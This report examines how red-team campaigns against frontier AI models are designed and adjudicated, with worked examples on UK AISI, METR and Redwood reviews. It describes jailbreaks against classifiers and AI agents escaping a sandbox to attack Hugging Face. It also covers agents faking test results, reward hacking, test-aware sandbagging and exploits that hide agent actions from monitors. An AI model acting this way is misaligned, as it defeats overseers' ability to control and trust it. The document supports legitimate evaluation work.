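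From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 by attacking a prototype, then attacking again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The two teams met about once a week, and the work continued through the release of both products. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by further training its classifiers, the automated filters that look for harmful content. OpenAI also set up special configurations for UK AISI based on earlier results, so each round affected what UK AISI could test in the next.

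OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. Universal jailbreaks were still possible, but they took sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many automatic warnings that would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned. Unlike such an attacker, UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and was working with OpenAI's account-banning system switched off.

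The growing difficulty is fairly good evidence that the repairs worked, since UK AISI knew the system better with every round. But UK AISI did all the testing, and it may also have been running out of ideas. A new team with the same access but none of the earlier reports would help tell the two explanations apart.

Anthropic ran a similar process with both governments' institutes, which tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting jailbreaks. It gave the testers documentation of known vulnerabilities, and says this helped them aim at promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". That is the main argument for sequential review, but Anthropic offers no comparison with testers who lacked the documents. One universal jailbreak the testers found disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards against the whole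 class of attacks. Another attack got past the classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, much like the "SAFE" notes that swayed AI code reviewers.

These accounts come from companies describing improvements to their own products. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the work led to security improvements, and UK AISI describes its role as finding vulnerabilities and helping developers strengthen safeguards. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

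Repeated testing also depends on the developer continuing to invite the testers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI early access, shortly after the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in cyber tests, 17 of them involving the previous version, Mythos 5. Ticong reports that Anthropic's own simulations found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs with the new version, compared with roughly 80 per cent before. Anthropic cautioned that these simulations do not predict real-world behaviour. The improvement may well be real, but UK AISI could not check it before the release.

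Findings go out of date when the model changes, and a team that skips everything on an old list will miss failed repairs. Suppose the developer tries to repair all 18 of the first team's flaws in the forty-flaw example and three repairs fail. A second team that skips the list misses all three, while a blind team, which finds 72 per cent of the flaws on the list, would find about two. This difference nearly cancels the 2.3 extra flaws that a later team finds by skipping the list. The later team could test every repair first, but this would use up some of the time it saved.

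### Reviewing the method instead of repeating the test

Sometimes an outside team can't realistically repeat the developer's test. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability.

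OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company did not ask outsiders to repeat the training because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise. Instead, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results. They were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper with results from a trial on an older model, o4-mini, and OpenAI took their comments into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. Early review can change the test itself instead of mostly adding caveats to finished results.

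According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. Seventeen came from METR (2025). Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which the older model o3 had not outscored experts, so METR thought the result on it could determine whether a model counted as High. METR asked for further checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all of them on a corrected one. OpenAI also added laboratory instructions with deliberate errors to the training data, which made its attempt to find the worst case more thorough.

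METR had less success with its request for clear criteria for the High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted and METR counts eight, apparently because METR considers this one only partly met.

The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was wise. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication, and asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper. METR says that its conclusions did not change. The reviewers improved OpenAI's test but did not produce a separate estimate of the danger. If OpenAI's training method missed a way to make the model more dangerous and no reviewer thought of it, the review would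 have missed it too. A blind team with its own method and enough computing power might have found it, had one been available.

SecureBio also tested the model directly and found that the version OpenAI had trained to be dangerous generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest comparable open model at the time. After two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, OpenAI alone compared them with its modified version and found them competitive. SecureBio's result was still correct, but it no longer showed whether gpt-oss would give attackers something they could not already download.

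### Reviews of a risk report

Since 2025, Anthropic has published risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic's arguments could anchor METR's reviewers, but METR has not always agreed with Anthropic.

The first report, a pilot in summer 2025, assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would commit sabotage by acting harmfully on its own. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible, and published a review by its own staff along with one by METR. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had drafts with and without redactions, so they could judge the argument on evidence missing from the public version.

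Later reviews had to keep up with changes to the reports, because a review of an old draft may no longer apply to the published text, just as a test of an old checkpoint may no longer apply to the released model. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then a version that Anthropic shared on March 3. In the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve the report in places.

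METR disagreed more sharply in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, but that does not mean METR thought the risk was high.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report and had very different levels of access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

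The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and also interviewed staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR estimated that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

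The two reviews covered different topics, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of access. Still, a reviewer with only the report can find weak arguments but will have trouble noticing what the report leaves out or understates. Anthropic's redactions also limited how much detail METR could publish about its estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A third reviewer with only the published documents would have to take much of METR's estimates on trust.

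Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to that of employees, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR should be able to find more with this access than it could from documents. But its staff will probably hear Anthropic's views on a risk before forming their own, so this access is better suited to checking Anthropic's reasoning than to providing a blind second opinion.

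## Combining reports from teams that worked blind

Teams in a sequential campaign add to one list of flaws, but blind teams hand in separate lists that the adjudicator has to merge. Merging them poorly can lose much of what the extra teams found.

### From sealed reports to one list

The adjudicator should wait until every team has reported before opening any report. An adjudicator who has read the institute's findings might unintentionally steer the firm towards them, for instance when answering a question about access. Each report should contain the complete record of each attack, including the prompts, the model version, the settings, and the number of failed attempts.

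A count of failed attempts helps the adjudicator reproduce a finding. An attack that works one time in fifty has an 82 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, so an adjudicator who tries it only ten times may wrongly reject the finding. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once takes 149 attempts. If the team reports that the attack worked 3 times in 150, the adjudicator knows how many times to try it, and can ask the team for a demonstration if it still doesn't work.

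The adjudicator also has to group duplicates. For repairs, two findings are duplicates if one fix would stop both attacks, and often nobody knows whether it would until the developer tries it. Keeping the original reports attached to each group lets the adjudicator split the group if the fix stops only one of the attacks.

Severity ratings are harder to merge, because averaging can hide a disagreement. Ratings of 2, 2 and 9 out of ten average 4.3, which isn't close to what any team reported. Taking the highest rating tends to overstate severity. If four teams' errors follow a bell curve around the right value, the highest rating will be too high by about one standard deviation on average, and adding more teams would increase that error. The adjudicator learns more by asking what the team that gave a 9 saw that the others didn't.

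The merged list should show which teams reported each flaw, along with the findings that the adjudicator rejected. The developer needs this record to calculate overlap and to see which teams find flaws that others miss. Teams should be able to see it too, because the adjudicator often works for the developer and so may have a reason to merge or downgrade awkward findings, and teams can object only if they know what happened to theirs.

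### Three ways to settle a disagreement

In a hypothetical example, two blind teams each judge the same 100 suspicious behaviours of a model, of which 20 are real flaws and 80 are harmless. Each team has a 70 per cent chance of flagging a real flaw and a 10 per cent chance of flagging a harmless behaviour, and the teams' errors are independent. The adjudicator can accept anything that either team flags, accept only what both flag, or send disagreements to an equally accurate third team.

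| Decision rule | Real flaws accepted (of 20) | Real flaws missed | False alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team alone | 14.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Either team is enough | 18.2 | 1.8 | 15.2 |
| Both teams must agree | 9.8 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Third team settles disagreements | 15.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Arbitration by a third team catches more real flaws than a single team and raises fewer false alarms, and the third team has to examine only about 23 of the 100 behaviours. Accepting any flaw that either team reports catches 2.5 more real flaws than arbitration but lets through 13 more false alarms, so it is the better rule if missing a real flaw is more than about five times as bad as investigating a false alarm.

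Arbitration looks less useful if some flaws are harder to recognize than others. If each team recognizes half of the real flaws 95 per cent of the time and the other half 45 per cent of the time, its average is still 70 per cent, but arbitration accepts only 14.2 real flaws, hardly more than one team would alone. Most disagreements about real flaws concern the hard ones, and a third team with the same weaknesses will dismiss more than half of those.

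Requiring agreement between teams is an even worse rule when they are searching for flaws. Both teams in the example judged every behaviour, but a red team that doesn't report a flaw has usually never tried the attack that would reveal it. In the forty-flaw example, two blind teams find 23 flaws on average, including 3.8 of the 20 hard ones. If the adjudicator kept only the flaws that both teams reported, 13 would remain, including only 0.2 of the hard ones, which a single team would usually miss.

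Requiring both teams to agree makes more sense for favourable verdicts. If a developer releases a model only when both teams call its safeguards adequate, one team's objection is enough to stop the release.

### A second reader for 99,013 mammograms

Another Dutch screening study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), shows how much a programme gains and loses by acting on every alarm. It followed 99,013 screening examinations in the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one blind, and either could recall the woman.

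| | First reader | Added by second reader | Both readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |
| False alarms per cancer found | 3.8 | 6.5 | 4.1 |

The second reader raised the number of cancers found by 13 per cent. The share of recalled women who had cancer fell slightly, from 21.0 to 19.7 per cent, and the difference could be chance. But among the 612 women whom only the second reader recalled, the share was only 13.4 per cent.

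The second reader's extra recalls are all cases that the first reader passed, so they contain few obvious cancers. A lower share of cancers among them therefore does not mean that the second reader is less skilled. A developer makes the same mistake if it judges a second red team by comparing the share of its new findings that turn out to be real with the first team's share.

After two years, the researchers knew of 866 cancers among the women screened, including those that appeared between screenings. The first reader had found 71 per cent of them, and the two readers together had found 81 per cent. The simple formula would give 92 per cent if both readers were equally good and all cancers were equally hard to see. Difficulty may have varied in part because some of the missed cancers were not visible on any reader's screen.

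The extra cancers that the second reader found also tended to be less aggressive. Among invasive cancers, 59 per cent of those that only the second reader caught had the most favourable grade, compared with 40 per cent of those the first reader caught. Coolen and colleagues note that some small, slow-growing cancers may never harm the woman, so finding them isn't always a benefit. A larger share of a second red team's extra findings could likewise be minor flaws.

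The comparison has a weakness that also applies to red teams. The first readers knew that a colleague would read the same images, so Coolen and colleagues can't be sure those readers would have read them the same way alone. A red team that knows three others are testing the same model may try less hard, or harder if it wants to outdo them.

### What arbitration adds

The Dutch programme had no arbitration, so its data can't show how many of the 82 extra cancers an arbitrator would have kept, or how many of the 530 false alarms an arbitrator would have removed. Coolen and colleagues discuss research by Posso and colleagues on screening with consensus and arbitration, in which one reader found 4.2 to 4.8 cancers per thousand screens and two readers found 4.6 to 5.2. Posso and colleagues considered these rates comparable. Coolen and colleagues think they found a clearer benefit largely because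 their sample was larger and the programmes were designed differently. Arbitrators may also have dismissed some cancers that only one reader had seen, as the third team does in the example with hard flaws, but these figures can't show whether that happened.

Teams can settle a disagreement about a jailbreak by trying to reproduce it, and a successful attack should outweigh any number of teams that missed it. A third opinion matters more when the evidence is still ambiguous, for example when two teams read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was deceiving its user.

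When the teams disagree, the arbitrator should see the evidence without the teams' names. It is also worth sending the arbitrator a sample of the findings the teams agreed on. In the Mayfield case, every FBI examiner agreed, so reviewing only disagreements within the FBI would never have caught the error.

### Why two competent teams get different results

Two teams can disagree about a model even when neither has made a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) attributes many differences to the harness, the software that gives a model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps. A model may finish a long task with one harness but not with another.

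A team's findings also depend on its token budget, the number of word fragments it lets the model read and write. When UK AISI raised this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a simulated hacking exercise, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. A team with the smaller budget would have reported a weaker model, and its report would have been accurate for that budget.

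Teams can also score the same work differently. METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. Counting every apparent success gave roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut the test's designers did not intend, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Two teams with identical transcripts could therefore report results that differ by a factor of two.

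Access to the model's reasoning can also change how a team interprets a result. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it believed that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control condition. A team that saw only the answers would have reported that the model did not underperform, but would have missed the signs that it suspected a test.

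How the adjudicator should combine the teams' results depends on the question. If the question is whether the model can do something dangerous, one genuine success is more informative than several failures, and averaging would understate the danger. The adjudicator must check that the success was genuine, that the model hadn't already seen the answer, and that an attacker could afford the budget. If the question is how often the model misbehaves, the adjudicator can pool the teams' counts only if they tested it under similar conditions. Comparing two models requires the same harness, tasks and scoring for both. METR, for example, re-evaluated models when it moved to a new testing framework.

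OpenAI now asks outside teams that measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding agent, and advises them on getting the best performance from a model. This should reduce the number of results that are low only because of a poor harness. But if Codex handles some kind of task badly, the teams could all underestimate the model on that task. If each team ran the Codex baseline and then its own method, the adjudicator would have a fair comparison and some independent evidence.

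The playbook is a developer's view of how others should test its products. It mainly warns that weak testing can make a model look safer than it is, but it also says that too large a budget can exaggerate a problem. A developer could use either argument to discount a result it dislikes. Settling budgets and scoring rules before opening the reports would make that harder.

### Separate accounts of the Hugging Face attack

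In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several organisations investigated. Hugging Face published its account on July 29, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a joint 91-page report.

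The most independent agreement came before any of these reports. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, not yet suspecting its own agents. OpenAI says its staff found Hugging Face credentials on July 20 among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies had collected this evidence separately, so the match strongly suggested that they were investigating the same event. An adjudicator grouping duplicate findings should look for similarly specific details that two teams are unlikely to share by chance.

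The joint report had much closer ties to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say that OpenAI chose the period they would study, and that the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. They included one of their seven questions at OpenAI's request. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. METR and Redwood also worked as a single team, and Wijk and colleagues mention that Greenblatt, the Redwood member, was under contract to METR.

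OpenAI read successive drafts of Wijk and colleagues' report, removed non-public information and gave feedback that changed its structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They wrote after hearing the views of OpenAI's researchers but did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI says that their assessment informed its own analysis. Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than the match on July 20, since most of the facts came from OpenAI's records.

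OpenAI's control over the data could have distorted the outside team's picture. At first it supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more, which its staff picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On August 3, the outside team proposed a broader search, but OpenAI went ahead with the existing data because reconstructing the rest would take much longer. The team then took random messages from the board the agents used to communicate and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. The results suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis, found that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of that activity, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged set.

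This check works much like capture-recapture, with the message board as one sample and the transcripts as the other. An adjudicator could check a red team's report the same way, by picking attacks at random from the developer's logs and seeing whether the team's records include them.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, though roughly 30 per cent mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records.

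The reports also seem to differ on whether the agents altered the evidence. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them, all of them small tests. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the ones the outside team received. An adjudicator could settle this by asking OpenAI which logs it meant. But the outside team's scope did not include checking OpenAI's claims, and nobody else appears to have had the job of reconciling the reports.

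According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks independent researchers in future investigations should have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved and a way to search training data for similar behaviour. In this case, the outside team eventually got nearly complete transcripts and interviews, but it couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

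### When AI agents do the merging

Suppose 20 AI agents investigate a model independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden problem. The chance that at least one finds it is 88 per cent. But if every agent offers an explanation, the adjudicator who combines their reports receives 20 explanations, of which only two are right on average. A vote would pick the correct one only if the wrong answers were all different, and agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake. The adjudicator therefore needs to test each explanation, for example by using it to predict how the investigated model will behave on new prompts and then trying them.

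Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with the Hugging Face data. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers spot-checked the work but had to trust much of it, and they found errors they had missed for some time. An early search for deception missed the faked results, which turned up only in later analysis. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

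GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They believe that human researchers would have avoided most of the errors if given enough time, but could not have read so much material in the time available. An adjudicator who uses AI to merge red-team reports could have people read a random sample of the original reports before seeing the AI's summary, then count what the summary left out.

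## What each design costs in time, access and coordination

Three red teams can need the same number of testing hours whether they work blind in parallel or in sequence. A parallel campaign ends sooner, but it requires the developer to give more people sensitive access at once and to keep the teams apart. A sequential campaign can take months, and its last team ends up knowing almost everything the others found.

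### Eighteen days or forty-five

In the invented campaign, the institute, the firm and the lab each test for ten working days, and the developer needs five working days for each round of repairs. Merging three separate reports takes another three days.

If the teams work in parallel, they all finish on day 10, the adjudicator has a single list on day 13, and the developer finishes the repairs on day 18, but no team has attacked the repaired model. If the teams work in sequence, with repairs after each one, the campaign takes 3 × 15 = 45 days. The firm and the lab can check the repairs made before they started, but nobody checks the final repairs.

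| Campaign | Working days | Repairs that an outside team has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 18 | None |
| Parallel, then one team retests for five days | 23 | All |
| Sequential, repairs after each team | 45 | The first two rounds of three |
| Sequential, one round of repairs at the end | 35 | None |

A developer can have outsiders test its repairs without running the whole campaign in sequence. A parallel campaign with a retest takes about half as long and covers every repair, but one team has only five days for the retest. In the sequential campaign, the firm and the lab have a combined 20 days to split between old flaws and new ones.

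Each extra team adds 15 days to the sequential campaign and almost nothing to the parallel one. If the institute starts late in the sequential campaign, the firm and the lab have to wait, and they may have booked other work. The five days for repairs are a guess. OpenAI fixed the hijacking attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day, whereas Anthropic had to redesign some of its safeguards after one jailbreak. With one-day repairs, the parallel campaign would take 14 days and the sequential one 33. At Lucent, two-person inspections with repairs in between took about twice as long as the other arrangements, though only four inspections were run that way.

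Early results can also go out of date during a long campaign. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for a system of independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Under that rule, some of the institute's report might have expired by day 31, when the lab starts work.

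### How long outside teams really get

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They found no frontier developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more time, and many gave much less. Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

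The testing period for GPT-6 Astra was also cut short. SecureBio agreed to five business days and scaled back its plans to fit, but got only four, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

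The next table applies the schedule to these windows, with the same three days for merging and five for each round of repairs.

| Testing days per team | Three teams in parallel | Three teams in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (SecureBio with Astra) | 12 | 27 |
| 10 (the invented campaign) | 18 | 45 |
| 20 (the EU Code's minimum) | 28 | 75 |

At the Code's minimum, three teams in sequence would take 15 weeks. Few developers would delay releasing a finished model that long unless a test had alarmed them. Charnock and colleagues point out that even during one 20-day window, the model may change so much that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

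Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If those are calendar days, 14 days include ten working days. If the developer wants everything finished before release and each round of repairs takes one day, three parallel teams would have six days each, and three sequential teams would have a little over two days each.

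According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, so they rely on existing tools such as public benchmarks and shared collections of prompts. A developer that hires three blind teams for four days each will therefore probably get less varied testing than it expects.

If a sequential team has four days and spends one of them reading the earlier reports, it loses a quarter of its time before its first attack. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that background information is worth less to evaluators who have no time to use it.

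Outside teams have sometimes had more time when they were not working to a release date. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month assessing the risk that AI agents would act against the wishes of the companies using them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A month is roughly the Code's 20 business days, but METR had to divide it among four companies.

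### Who holds sensitive access, and when

Charnock and colleagues sort outside evaluations into three access levels, which they match to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the team can do with the model | What it learns about the developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the replies and reasoning, including from versions with no refusal training or with the filters off | Brief statements about the results, such as yes-or-no answers |
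| AL2 | Train the model further on its own data, see how likely the model was to choose each word, and see how the filters respond | A detailed description of the methods behind the reported results |
| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full internal reports and transcripts |

They consider AL2 within developers' reach today. When they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried AL3, which gives full access to a model's internal workings, on a closed model.

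Under these levels, a team that gets deeper access to the model also learns more about what the developer has already found. That suits a team checking the developer's work, but a blind team would want AL3's access to the model and only AL1's information about earlier results. Charnock and colleagues say a developer needn't offer the same level on every dimension, which allows for this mixture. They also mention a case in which a developer told a team very little. OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A confirmation like that can't influence the team's tests if the developer waits until the team has reported.

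Deeper access is also more dangerous. A version of the model that never refuses could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who learns how the filters work could leak ways around them, and one who sees the probabilities the model assigns to words may be able to work out details of its design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with accounts that close automatically, activity logs, and limits that restrict evaluators to the access their task requires.

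In a parallel campaign, three teams need such accounts and enough computing power for all their tests at the same time, and the developer has three times as many people to vet and watch in the same fortnight. In a sequential campaign, the developer can reuse one arrangement and close each account before opening the next. Total exposure is similar, since each team holds access for ten days either way, but a small security staff may find it easier to watch one team at a time.

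Testers still know the jailbreaks after their accounts are closed, however, and a sequential campaign spreads that knowledge to more teams. After a blind parallel campaign, each team knows only its own findings. After a sequential one, the institute knows one team's findings, the firm knows two teams' and the lab knows all three teams', so the teams hold six sets of findings in total instead of three. With five teams, the total would be 15 instead of 5. If a working attack from the institute's report appears online after a sequential campaign, the leak could have come from any of the teams.

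A developer can reduce this risk by naming the weak areas but withholding the exact prompts, or by letting the lab read earlier reports only on the developer's premises. But without the exact prompts, a later team loses much of the benefit of testing in sequence.

### Contracts, contacts and keeping teams apart

Every outside team takes up the developer's staff time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the research organisation GovAI, describes what evaluators may need when they work on a developer's premises, including background checks, company devices, supervised workspaces and escorts. Arranging these takes time from engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers. To save effort, the paper suggests using standard contracts and having one staff member coordinate the assessment.

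Using a single coordinator for all three teams is efficient but makes a blind campaign harder to run. Suppose the firm asks whether the filter reads attached files. If the coordinator sends the answer to all three teams, the institute and the lab learn what the firm is testing. If only the firm gets the answer, the teams no longer have the same information. The second problem is easier to manage, because the adjudicator can read a log of the answers afterwards and allow for the differences. A developer could also give each team its own contact, who doesn't know what the other teams have found, but that takes three people.

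The two designs also need different contracts. In a parallel campaign, each team agrees to keep its findings from the others until all have reported. In a sequential campaign, the contract has to let the developer give the institute's report to the firm and the lab, and the institute may object. Apollo Research's general rules, for example, are to share sensitive information with as few people as is practical. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government website, notes that disclosure habits also vary by type of evaluator. A government agency, a private firm and a university lab may each expect something different.

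Circulating reports creates another legal risk. Charnock and colleagues note that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report written after a data breach. In a sequential campaign, the firm and the lab both hold copies of the institute's report, so a court could demand it from more parties.

### A few dozen evaluators

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A parallel campaign needs several of them to be free during the same two weeks, which is hard to arrange at short notice. A sequential campaign can fit around their other work if the developer can wait.

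The small number also makes independence harder. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies, and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. The evaluators also know each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and OpenAI later chose all three organisations as assessors. A blind design can stop evaluators from exchanging findings during a campaign, but it can't remove the ideas and methods they already share.

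Deciding who pays is just as difficult. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it concedes that this and its need for access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Brundage and colleagues want the field to look urgently for ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also suggest that evaluators form consortia when none of them has all the necessary expertise, but the members of a consortium would count as one team in a blind design.

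Hiring several teams doesn't solve this problem if the developer pays them all and chooses whether to invite them back. Each team then has the same reason to be gentle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It would help to have teams with different sources of money, such as a government institute, a charity-funded nonprofit and a commercial firm.

So far, the law does little to change the balance. NPR reported that European rules recommend outside evaluators but do not require them. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, however, must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, according to Charnock and colleagues. They also cite an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Such an audit is a different task from red teaming, and one auditor is enough to meet the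 requirement. As these sources describe them, none of these rules requires a developer to use more than one team on the same question.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside teams use a model through an interface that the developer sets up. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with roughly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators.

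In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made one system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to look at it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Several blind teams working from outside, however skilled, would probably all have missed it.

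METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on a computer that stayed in the building. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI later told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards but, as in the parallel campaign that ends on day 18, they had not tested the repairs. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, so their results describe the system as it stood on or before July 21.

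Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its embedded evaluators should settle in advance. They were not writing about rival teams, but the answers would also determine whether two teams in the same company could work blind.

| Question | Main options | Consequence for a second team |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's AI agents, limits on those agents, the model's alignment | Findings can overlap only if both teams examine the same area |
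| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | Staff who talk to both teams can carry news between them |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | The longer they stay, the harder it is to keep them apart |
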